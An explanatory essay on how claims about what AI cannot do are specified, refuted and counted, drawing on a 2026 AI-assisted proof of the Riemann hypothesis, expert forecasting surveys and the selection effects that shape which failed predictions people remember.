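# Refuted claims about the limits of AI and how to weigh new ones

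## What does it mean to say that AI cannot do something, and how could such claims be counted?

Since the 1950s, critics of artificial intelligence and many of its own researchers have made limit claims, which are statements that some class of AI systems cannot do some task now, within a stated period, or ever. Many of the best-known limit claims turned out to be false. Some people conclude that the next one will probably be false too, while others reply that the old mistakes have little bearing on the new case. Judging between these views requires counting past claims, and that requires knowing exactly what each claim ruled out.

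### Basic terms

Most current disputes concern deep learning, which uses artificial neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers train it by running examples through it and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. In a deep network, later layers build on patterns picked up by earlier ones. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) credits deep learning with most of AI's recent successes and notes that for decades researchers generally believed such networks were too hard to train.

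A language model is a neural network trained on text. It takes in text and gives a score to every possible next fragment; other software then picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The starting text is called the prompt. Tool use means connecting the model to outside software, such as a program that runs code or the web search mentioned in *Language Models* (2023), a guide for lay readers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets researchers compare systems.

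### The four parts of a limit claim

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his economics midterms by 2029. The bet specified a class of systems (any AI), an ability (undergraduate economics), a test (an A on Caplan's exam) and a time limit (2029). Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) reports in the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* that OpenAI's GPT-4 got an A two months later and Caplan lost the bet.

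Few claims about AI's limits specify all four parts. "Neural networks cannot reason" loosely identifies a class of systems and an ability, but gives no test or time frame. Whether the claim is true can depend on how each part is specified.

Whether a claim about the limits of AI is true can depend on what counts as the system. Users never deal with a bare language model. Software cuts their text into fragments, chooses among the continuations the model has scored, inserts the developer's instructions and sometimes runs code. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, count only the trained network as the model and treat everything around it as background conditions. They admit that this is largely a convention, and they would treat sufficiently complex surrounding software as creating a new model. A claim that language models cannot multiply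 long numbers might therefore be true of a network alone but false once a calculator is attached.

Performance on a test can just as easily fail to match the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If the test uses only Yuan dynasty vases, his score is evidence of this ability only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. He may have the ability but fail because the light is poor, or lack it but pass because he has already seen the same vases with their labels on. A language model can also pass without having the ability, as when a model instructed to answer "57" to every question gets 23 plus 34 right without adding the numbers.

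Harding and Sharadin say, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs and leave open whether a model is an agent. Under this definition, a failure alone does not show that a model lacks a capability. Including examples in the prompt or asking the model to work step by step raises scores on many tasks, and dividing the text differently raised them on one set of abstract puzzles. These are forms of what researchers call elicitation, the use of prompts, tools, sampling and further training to bring out what a model can do. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) applies the same caution to individual test questions, which a model may miss because the wording was ambiguous or the scoring software misread its answer.

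A dispute from 2025 shows how much a claim about AI's limits can depend on the test. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of increasing difficulty. Critics took the models' failures as conclusive evidence that they cannot reason. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran two of the puzzles and found that the reported collapse in one of them, River Crossing, depended on configurations that have no solution. On solvable configurations, the models handled more than 100 pairs of travellers. The Apple study had described its puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", but the critics left out that qualification.

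"Cannot" can also mean different degrees of inability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between a capability being completely absent, partly present and robustly present. One genuine success refutes the claim of complete absence, but not the weaker and often more useful claim that a model cannot do the task dependably. According to the same survey, researchers usually settle such conflicts informally, with one side producing a surprising failure and the other explaining away an impressive score.

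Claims about what AI cannot do also differ in the time they cover. A present-tense claim about the models of June 2025 can stay true whatever the models of 2026 do. A claim with a deadline can be refuted at any time until the deadline. An impossibility claim, the strongest kind, is that no system of the class could ever do the task. Writers often switch between these kinds of claim without noticing. Leech and colleagues were unusually careful, warning that many of their own specific statements about AI's limitations would probably be invalid within one or two years.

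### One event, three verdicts

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He said he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model (quoted in Dupré, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct after several independently written checkers accepted it.

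Did that refute the claim that neural networks cannot reason? Suppose that in 2020 somebody had made the claim precise in one of these ways:

| Version | Systems | Ability | Test | Scope | After the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Neural networks working with a human expert and software tools | Mathematical reasoning | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that independent checkers accept | Before 2030 | Refuted |
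| Unassisted | Neural networks working from a single prompt, with no further human guidance | Mathematical reasoning | The same proof | Before 2030 | Open |
| Inner process | All transformers, the type of network behind today's language models | Logical, systematic thinking | The computation itself must fit the definition; outputs do not count | Ever | Open |

A claim about a limit of AI counts as refuted when a system of the specified class has done the task by the specified test. Alpöge and Claude did what the assisted version ruled out. The unassisted version survives because Claude did not work alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but points to months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician; as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. The unassisted version also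 survives because its test is very demanding. If the test had been to solve any open problem in mathematics, the claim would have been refuted a month earlier. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays the contrast between Alpöge's long collaboration and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

A model could prove any theorem, however hard, without refuting the inner-process version of the claim. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) defends something close to this version, arguing that the standard definitions of reasoning do not fit the computations a transformer performs. Such a claim is legitimate, and Harding and Sharadin allow for tests that look at a model's internal states, but its defender still has to say what finding inside a network would show it wrong. The 2025 paper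 also cites experiments in which models fail simple tasks as illustrations of their logical shortcomings, but anyone who counts failures against a model has to count successes in its favour.

Even the assisted version of the claim can avoid refutation if the test changes. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share and follow, and that gives them insight. By that definition, the seventeen million lines of code are not yet a proof. One may well think that mathematics is for producing proofs of this kind. If the person in 2020 had asked for one, the assisted version would still be open, but adding the requirement afterwards changes the verdict without any change in the facts.

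Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people deny that an AI will do something and, once it has, say that nobody ever denied it. Some disagreements about old claims are more honest. Gary Marcus published an article in 2022 about deep learning hitting a wall, and many readers took the later progress as evidence against him. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he grants that the progress was immense but answers that the article was about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling (larger models and more data) would not be enough. A phrase like "hitting a wall" doesn't specify a test, so it can support either reading. The remedy in both cases is to specify all four parts before looking at the outcome.

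### Counting refutations

A base rate is the share of a defined set of past claims that systems refuted within a defined period:

base rate = claims refuted within the period ÷ all claims in the set

The numerator, the number of refuted claims, is usually easy to count because refutations make news. The denominator is harder to count because it has to include claims that nobody talks about any more. The period matters because a claim made last year has had less time to be refuted than one made in 1970.

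The answer can vary widely, as an invented example shows. In it, ten people each claim in the same year that there is something machines cannot do, and someone follows all ten claims for the next ten years.

| Claim: no machine will… | Named a test? | What happened in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| win the town chess championship | Yes | Done in year 2 |
| transcribe a court hearing with under 1 percent of words wrong | Yes | Done in year 4 |
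| translate a novel that a publisher prints unedited | Yes | Done in year 9 |
| drive a taxi in any city in any weather | Yes | Done in one dry city in year 3 |
| read any hospital scan as well as a panel of doctors | Yes | Done for lung scans only in year 5 |
| fold a stranger's laundry in five minutes | Yes | Not done |
| understand jokes; be creative; have common sense; know what words mean (four claims) | No | People still disagree |

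Six of the claims named a test. If a claim counts as refuted only when an AI does the full task within ten years of the claim, three of the six were refuted. That gives a base rate of 50 percent.

The rate also depends on what counts as a claim. Including the four vague claims lowers it to three in ten, or 30 percent, because there is no test for them to meet and so they can never enter the numerator. A researcher must also decide whether to count a claim repeated by five critics once or five times.

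The share also depends on what counts as refuted. If the taxi in one dry city and the lung scans are close enough to count, five of the six claims have been refuted, or 83 percent. Real claims constantly raise this problem, often because they are hedged. The 2021 paper that introduced the MATH benchmark of competition problems warned that larger budgets and models would be impractical for strong mathematical reasoning "if scaling trends continue", and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. *Situational Awareness* recounts that the best score then rose from about 5 to 50 percent within roughly a year. Whether that refuted the warning depends on whether the old trends had continued and how much of the gain came from new methods.

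Finally, if we stop counting after five years, the novel has not yet found a publisher, and the rate for the six testable claims on the strict standard is two in six, or 33 percent. Different combinations of these choices give rates from 20 percent (all ten claims, full tasks only, five years) to 83 percent for the same ten claims. Each figure is correct under its own counting rules, but a percentage given without those rules is close to meaningless.

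To apply a base rate to a new claim, one also has to choose which past claims to compare it with, a set called the reference class. Someone estimating the chance that a particular aircraft will crash could look at all aircraft, aircraft of the same make, or one airline's aircraft over the last ten years, and would get a different rate each time. Similarly, the claim that language models will never run a hospital ward is a claim about AI, deep learning, medicine and replacing a whole job, and each of these descriptions gives it a different reference class.

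### The argument from the record

*Situational Awareness* gives the popular form of the inference: sceptics keep saying that deep learning will not be able to do some task, they keep turning out wrong, and so one should "never bet against deep learning". A footnote supplies the evidence, which is Caplan's bet, a 2022 prediction by the AI researcher Yann LeCun about physical reasoning, and two rounds of predictions by Marcus. These are items for a numerator. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

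1. Most past limit claims about AI turned out to be false (the counting premise).
2. The new claim resembles those past claims in the respects that matter (the resemblance premise).
3. So the new claim is probably false.

This is reasoning from a proportion to a single case. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, just as a particular healthy forty-year-old can die within the year even though most survive it. The conclusion also needs a time frame. If the new claim is only that today's models cannot do something, a record of claims that were refuted after five or ten years is a reason to expect that later models will do the task, but not a reason to think the claim is false today.

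People can reject the argument without disputing the history. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* accepts that deep learning researchers have a record of proving sceptics wrong, but disputes the premise that the remaining barriers resemble the past ones. It argues that the past barriers were technical while the remaining ones are partly social, and that recognising an image is a different sort of problem from predicting whether a person will commit a crime.

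The counting premise depends on how often claims about AI's limits have proved wrong. Selection effects may distort the tally, because some claims are more likely than others to enter the record, so it matters which claims people remember. Other questions are why a single success can refute a claim of impossibility while almost nothing can confirm one, and how long AI has taken to meet declared challenges, the tasks that people publicly said machines could not do.

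The resemblance premise depends largely on whether a barrier is a limit in principle, which follows from mathematics, physics or the definition of a system, or a limit in practice, which follows from present data, cost and skill. Useful comparisons include the impossibility claims that held in science and engineering and the criticisms of AI methods that turned out to be right. Knowledge that people have but cannot put into words may be a different kind of barrier.

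Even if we accept both premises, we still have to decide whether past refutations count against a new claim at all, and what probability a researcher should then give that claim. That probability bears on whether a claimed limit can justify dismissing the risks of AI.

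## How often have claims about AI's limits proved wrong?

Nobody seems to have taken a defined set of claims about AI's limits and tracked whether each one proved right or wrong. Researchers and bloggers have counted related things, such as one critic's assertions, the dates experts gave for AI milestones, and papers on the failings of language models. Most of these counts are about how fast AI would improve rather than what it could never do.

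### One critic's claims

The largest tally for a single sceptic covers Gary Marcus. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Dave Goldblatt searched the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022 and extracted 2,218 claims he considered testable. He then had Claude and ChatGPT judge them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. His main finding is that Marcus is right more often than wrong on claims that evidence can settle.

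The verdicts vary a good deal by subject. Goldblatt gave some of the figures in a Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage carries. The models rated 57 percent of 120 claims about hallucination (a model presenting invented material as fact) as supported, and 41 percent of 63 claims about a financial bubble in AI as contradicted. Marcus did worst on the claim that deep learning is hitting a wall, which he repeated more often as the contrary evidence grew. These "wall" claims are the closest in the dataset to claims about AI's limits, but the models had to supply their own test to score them.

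No human verified the verdicts, as the project's own documentation states. Claude judged all 2,218 claims and stored each verdict without a reason or a source. ChatGPT separately sorted the material into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' own documentation. Goldblatt says the two agree on the clear-cut groups of claims and disagree on borderline ones, and he concedes that nobody can audit the dataset claim by claim. For example, the file marks as supported, without explanation, Marcus's February 2023 claim that the driver-assistance systems of the day were nowhere close to handling real-world complexity.

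Verdicts produced this way may be unreliable. Particle.news' *Study Finds Top AI Models Disagree on Two‑Thirds of Real‑World Fact Checks* reports a May 2026 test by Lenz Research in which five AI systems judged 1,000 claims submitted by users and disagreed on 672. On about 343 claims, at least two systems gave verdicts two or more categories apart on a four-category scale. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact also found multiple errors when it put claims to several leading models, though many of those claims concerned breaking news, which is harder to judge than a blog post from 2022.

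Even if every verdict were correct, the dataset would not give a base rate for claims about AI's limits, because much of what Marcus writes is about companies, marketing or money. Other entries are hard to get wrong. One critic in the discussion cited "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", a remark about a faulty AI picture that the dataset counts as supported. Entries like this raise Marcus's score but don't show how often his claims about AI's limits have been right.

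### A late forecast is not a limit claim

Much of the other evidence consists of forecasts. A forecaster who says AI will probably do something by 2054 believes AI can do it. If AI does it in 2026, the predicted date was too late, but that doesn't refute any claim about what AI cannot do.

The most dramatic late forecast concerns mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has repeated since 2016. As Benjamin Todd recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. These are seven famous mathematical questions, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each one.

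AI reached that point about 28 years sooner. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026, when OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude followed in November. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both among the long-standing problems resolved that year with substantial help from AI, along with the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) also places the change in 2026, when language models gained the ability to do mathematical research and old problems began to be solved one after another.

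Still, a median of 2054 means an even chance of success before that date, and a researcher who gave that answer could also have assigned some probability to success by 2027. Todd did state such a probability in his own forecast, giving 7 percent by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off". One such miss is weak evidence of bias, since even a calibrated forecaster's 7 percent predictions come true about 7 percent of the time. Repeated misses in the same direction would be much stronger evidence.

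The wording of the question matters too. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. Comparing this forecast with the ESPAI answer of a year earlier, which looks far less optimistic, doesn't show how far expert opinion had moved. Substantial assistance is an easier test to meet, and different people were answering after another year of progress.

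Marcus came closer to making a limit claim about the same events. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. A flat denial like this belongs in a count of limit claims, unlike a median date.

### Milestones that experts dated in advance

The 2016 AI Impacts survey offers a better set of cases, because researchers predicted dates for 32 specific tasks and enough time has passed to check many of them. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged that the experts had expected AI to do about 9 of the tasks by February 2023 and that it had done 10.

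He also calculated the experts' Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the average, over all tasks, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The experts scored 0.19. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who answered 50 percent every time would score 0.25.

Levermore then tested whether the experts had been too cautious or too bold. The score would have worsened to 0.27 if every expert date had been 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.26 if every date had been correspondingly closer. So there was little sign of a general bias in either direction, though AI had moved faster than expected in writing text and code and slower in robotics and game playing. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which looked at the same 32 milestones and so adds no new cases, also concluded that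 the experts had got the overall pace "just right".

Levermore's analysis has several weaknesses. He decided for himself which tasks AI had done, and his 90 percent confidence interval runs from 7 to 15. He counted only public achievements. He also rounded the experts' probabilities down instead of working out the whole curve, which makes the experts look more conservative than they were. Their answers also depended on how the question was framed. When asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty hit, they said in ten years, but when asked for the chance of it within ten years, they said 27.5 percent. Levermore published on 1 March 2023, about two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4.

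Later rounds of the survey seem to have done worse on language tasks. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* pointed out that the experts surveyed in 2022 had given estimates of about five years for several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and for at least one that AI had already reached. The reader's comment isn't backed by a full scoring, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives similar examples, including writing a high school history essay, which experts had expected to take years.

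Expert opinion can also shift quickly. Korzekwa and colleagues report that the 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every possible task by 2047. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060. Someone trying to show that "the experts" had been wrong could get quite different results depending on which survey they picked.

### Forecasts of test scores

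Benchmark forecasts can be checked against a score, which avoids arguments about whether AI has done a task. Most of them were too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes two forecasting contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted scores on two difficult benchmarks, and forecasters did so again in a follow-up for 2023. Progress exceeded the forecasts both times, and AI experts underestimated it even more than the forecasters did.

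A larger tournament gave the opposite ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made predictions between June and October 2022. Some were domain experts and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Across all subjects, which included nuclear war and pandemics, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists scores on the MATH benchmark among the surprises.

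According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's results, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI outcomes that later occurred, and experts gave 24.6 percent. Both figures are low, but this measure leaves out outcomes that did not occur, so a forecaster who gave 90 percent to everything would score very well. A fair comparison would also need the probabilities given to those outcomes.

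Todd's article covers the most recent period, the 18 months to October 2026. He finds the same order: superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events that leaders said would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score reached 94 percent by September 2026. He had expected 97 percent in 2030, so he was right that AI could do it but more than three years out on the date. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, but the score was already 53 percent at the end of 2025.

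Todd graded his own forecasts, and the sample is small. In two of his five panel forecasts, AI progressed faster than the range he had given. He did well on the length of software task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, and his revenue forecast may turn out too high. The questions also overlap, because someone who underestimates AI progress in general will underestimate it in both mathematics and programming. Those two errors are hardly independent evidence.

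The bias does not affect everyone equally. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at 421 people whom the AI Digest, a website about AI, recruited mainly through its newsletter and X. Most were early in their careers, and half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 turned out as follows.

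| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

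These forecasters were nearly exact on FrontierMath, where Todd's later forecast for the following year was far too low. They overestimated progress on one benchmark and clearly underestimated it on two. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. A group that already expects fast progress can forecast it fairly well, so the underestimates elsewhere may be due as much to who was asked as to how hard AI is to predict.

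Superforecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they gave an even chance that a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, while the experts gave the same chance for 2030. But both groups expected models to manage tasks of only about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and Todd records that AI had passed three hours in April, the month the survey opened.

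### Predictions that ran ahead of AI

People also predict abilities too early, and a count of refuted limit claims leaves those mistakes out. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, gave dates and numbers for rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in February 2026. They estimated a pace for each quantity, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

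Overall, they estimated that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a year's worth of predicted change took around 18 months. In July they revised this to about 75 percent, or 16 months, based on preliminary data. Their worst benchmark prediction was for SWE-bench Verified, where they expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's prediction, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

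The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped the predictions into categories, and different averages of those categories range from 58 to 66 percent. The individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figures but publish both sets. It also matters that the scenario described the course of events they thought most likely, which, as Todd notes, came earlier than their median forecast.

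Their error has been shrinking, and on one measure it has reversed. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their forecasts forward in April because AI agents were getting better at programming faster than expected. The amount by which AI speeds up AI research was behind the scenario in February, but *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put it five months ahead in November. That result rests on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that progress at Anthropic is about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

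So well-informed people with clear predictions have made the mistake of expecting progress too early. In this case, the change they expected in a year took 16 or 18 months, which is a minor error compared with expecting a mathematical breakthrough in 30 years and seeing it in two.

### The size of the denominator

All these counts start from a short list, but there are far more statements about what language models do badly. For *LLLMs*, a survey of research on the limitations of large language models, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected almost 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025 and kept the 64,110 whose title or abstract contained a relevant keyword. A language model then rated how far each abstract discussed limitations, which left 14,648 papers. By early 2025, such work made up more than 30 percent of all papers on language models, and reasoning was its most common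 topic.

That figure counts papers, not claims about limits. To check their method, Kostikova and colleagues had people rate 445 of the abstracts. Of these, 277 mentioned a limitation, but 169 did so only briefly, often to justify a new method. Limitations were a major focus in 46, including 9 that were about nothing else. Even a paper devoted to a limitation may claim only that certain models have it now.

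Still, the number puts lists of famous refutations in proportion. If each of the 14,648 papers contained one limit claim, a hundred refuted claims would be less than 1 percent of the total, and a thousand would be about 7 percent. The true share could be much higher, since later models may have overcome many of the failures without anyone going back to check. Kostikova and colleagues did not set out to check, so their survey doesn't include a count of refuted claims.

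### What base rate do these counts allow?

The 2016 milestones are the closest thing to a proper base rate, because AI Impacts fixed the list in advance and Levermore judged every item. A sceptic who predicted in 2016 that AI would do none of the 32 tasks by early 2023 would have been wrong about 10 of them, or 31 percent. Levermore's interval of 7 to 15 tasks puts that share between 22 and 47 percent.

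Goldblatt's figures are compatible with this but are much weaker evidence. If models judged 57 percent of Marcus's hallucination claims to be supported, at most 43 percent were contradicted, and most of those claims are about present faults, not future limits. The forecasting studies show that many people underestimated how fast AI would improve, sometimes by decades, but they do not measure what share of claims about AI's limits failed.

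A defensible estimate is therefore that about one fifth to one half of claims that AI will not do a specific, checkable task within six or seven years prove wrong. This estimate comes from a single list of 32 tasks that survey designers drew up, and critics may choose different tasks for their own claims. The share for those 32 tasks can't have fallen since 2023, because a task that AI has done stays done, and it has probably risen, given the progress in language and mathematics since then. These counts don't support any figure for claims that AI will never do something.

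## Which claims are remembered, and how does that distort the record?

Most people judge the record by the old predictions they happen to have heard, rather than by a list fixed in advance, like the 2016 milestones. Wrong predictions spread more widely than right ones. If this selection effect is strong enough, it can seem that nearly all the claims were refuted when only a minority were.

### How forgetting changes the share

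Suppose critics have made 200 claims about the limits of AI, and AI systems have refuted 60 of them, or 30 percent. The other 140 are either correct or still open. Suppose also that people remember a refuted claim with probability 0.6 and any other claim with probability 0.05. On average, they remember 36 refuted claims (60 × 0.6) and 7 others (140 × 0.05), so about 84 percent of the claims they remember have been refuted.

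These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. In general, if *p* is the true share of refuted claims, *a* the probability that people remember a refuted claim and *b* the probability that they remember any other:

remembered share = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

*a* and *b* affect the share of refuted claims only through their ratio. Halving both would leave fewer claims in circulation, but 84 percent of them would still be refuted ones.

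| True share refuted | Chance of remembering a refuted claim | Chance of remembering any other | Share refuted among remembered claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 30% |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 46% |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 72% |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 84% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 18% |

Someone who knows of 43 claims, 36 of them refuted, can't work out what share of all claims were refuted without knowing how memorable refuted claims are relative to surviving ones. The true share is 84 percent if people remember both kinds equally well, 63 percent if refuted claims are three times as memorable, and 30 percent if they are 12 times as memorable. So having heard mostly about sceptics who were wrong is weak evidence that most sceptics were wrong. If people remember surviving claims better, the true share is above 84 percent.

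### Wrong predictions make better stories

In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Turk, a supposed machine that played chess against the public. He argued that it must be a fraud because no pure machine could cope with the unpredictability of the game. *What are some tasks where AI exceeded human expectations?* credits Poe with correctly concluding that the Turk was a fraud, but includes his essay because he was wrong about what machines could do.

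Sound scepticism about AI is seldom remembered. Muehlhauser (2016) studied early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and found a good deal of sound scepticism in a 1961 panel discussion. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, were trying to persuade John Pierce of Bell Labs that he underrated computers. Minsky thought it possible, though unlikely, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than the 704. Minsky also offered to bet that the 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked whether he would live to see such bets settled.

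Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was on the same panel. He suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer from any that existed, one in which groups of components carry out a function together. In 1963 he added that he expected no spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Muehlhauser considers Shannon's expectations reasonable in hindsight, but a correct forecast of slow progress doesn't make a memorable anecdote.

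A correct claim can become famous if it has consequences. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that machine translation of general scientific text was not an immediate prospect. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, and histories of AI still mention the report.

People also prefer to quote bold claims. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger promises to log "the loudest public predictions about AI". By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 forecasts, and one of those five had come true. That 20 percent success rate applies only to loud forecasts, and quieter ones may have done better.

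Early AI researchers disagreed more than the famous quotations suggest. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. About 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, but 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was even more cautious in 1960. He estimated that people and computers would think in partnership for 15 years before machines could do much alone, but allowed that it might be 10 or 500. A range that wide is hard to prove wrong, so people don't quote it as a failed prediction.

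The tendency to remember sweeping claims probably also inflates the apparent failure rate of claims about AI's limits. One success is enough to refute "no machine will ever play chess". The narrower claim that current methods will not produce a strong chess program within five years is more likely to be right, but it is also easier to forget.

### Lists that collect one kind of error

Websites that compile failed predictions usually collect only one kind of failure. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) has 18 entries for the years 1958 to 2017, all forecasts of rapid progress. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* is limited to the same kind, as its title indicates. *What are some tasks where AI exceeded human expectations?* collects the opposite cases, such as chess and Go, where people expected machines to fail or to need much longer.

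The same event can appear in both kinds of list. When the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it refuted Poe. It also missed a prediction by Herbert Simon, another founder of AI research, by about 30 years, since he had said in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years. Someone who reads only one of these stories will get an accurate account, but will learn only that sceptics get refuted or only that enthusiasts do.

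People who draw a general lesson from such a list can easily forget how the compiler chose the entries. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* ends with the advice that "timelines are almost always too short". But its compiler set out to find timelines that were too short, so the list could hardly have led to a different conclusion.

Rules that seem neutral can also distort the record. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 failed predictions, each from a different person and with a deadline that has passed. Most were too optimistic, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus appears as a counterexample. The deadline rule makes the entries easier to check, but it excludes anyone who said machines would never do something, because "never" has no deadline.

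Compilers also have to decide what counts as failure. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and said people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions also cites the profession's growth. These employment figures are fair evidence against his advice on training, but they don't measure how well the software performs, which is what he forecast.

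Researchers' collections can be lopsided too. Muehlhauser examined a well-known set of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70 percent came from three narrow groups:

- 5 from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971;
- 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s;
- 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

That makes 46 of the 65. (Muehlhauser gives 29 for the remainder, which must be a slip for 19.) Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, assembled the original collection. The institute had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the 1990s futurists had co-founded it. Muehlhauser suspects that people searching with other contacts, for instance in machine learning, would have found rather different forecasts, and he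 warns against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the set.

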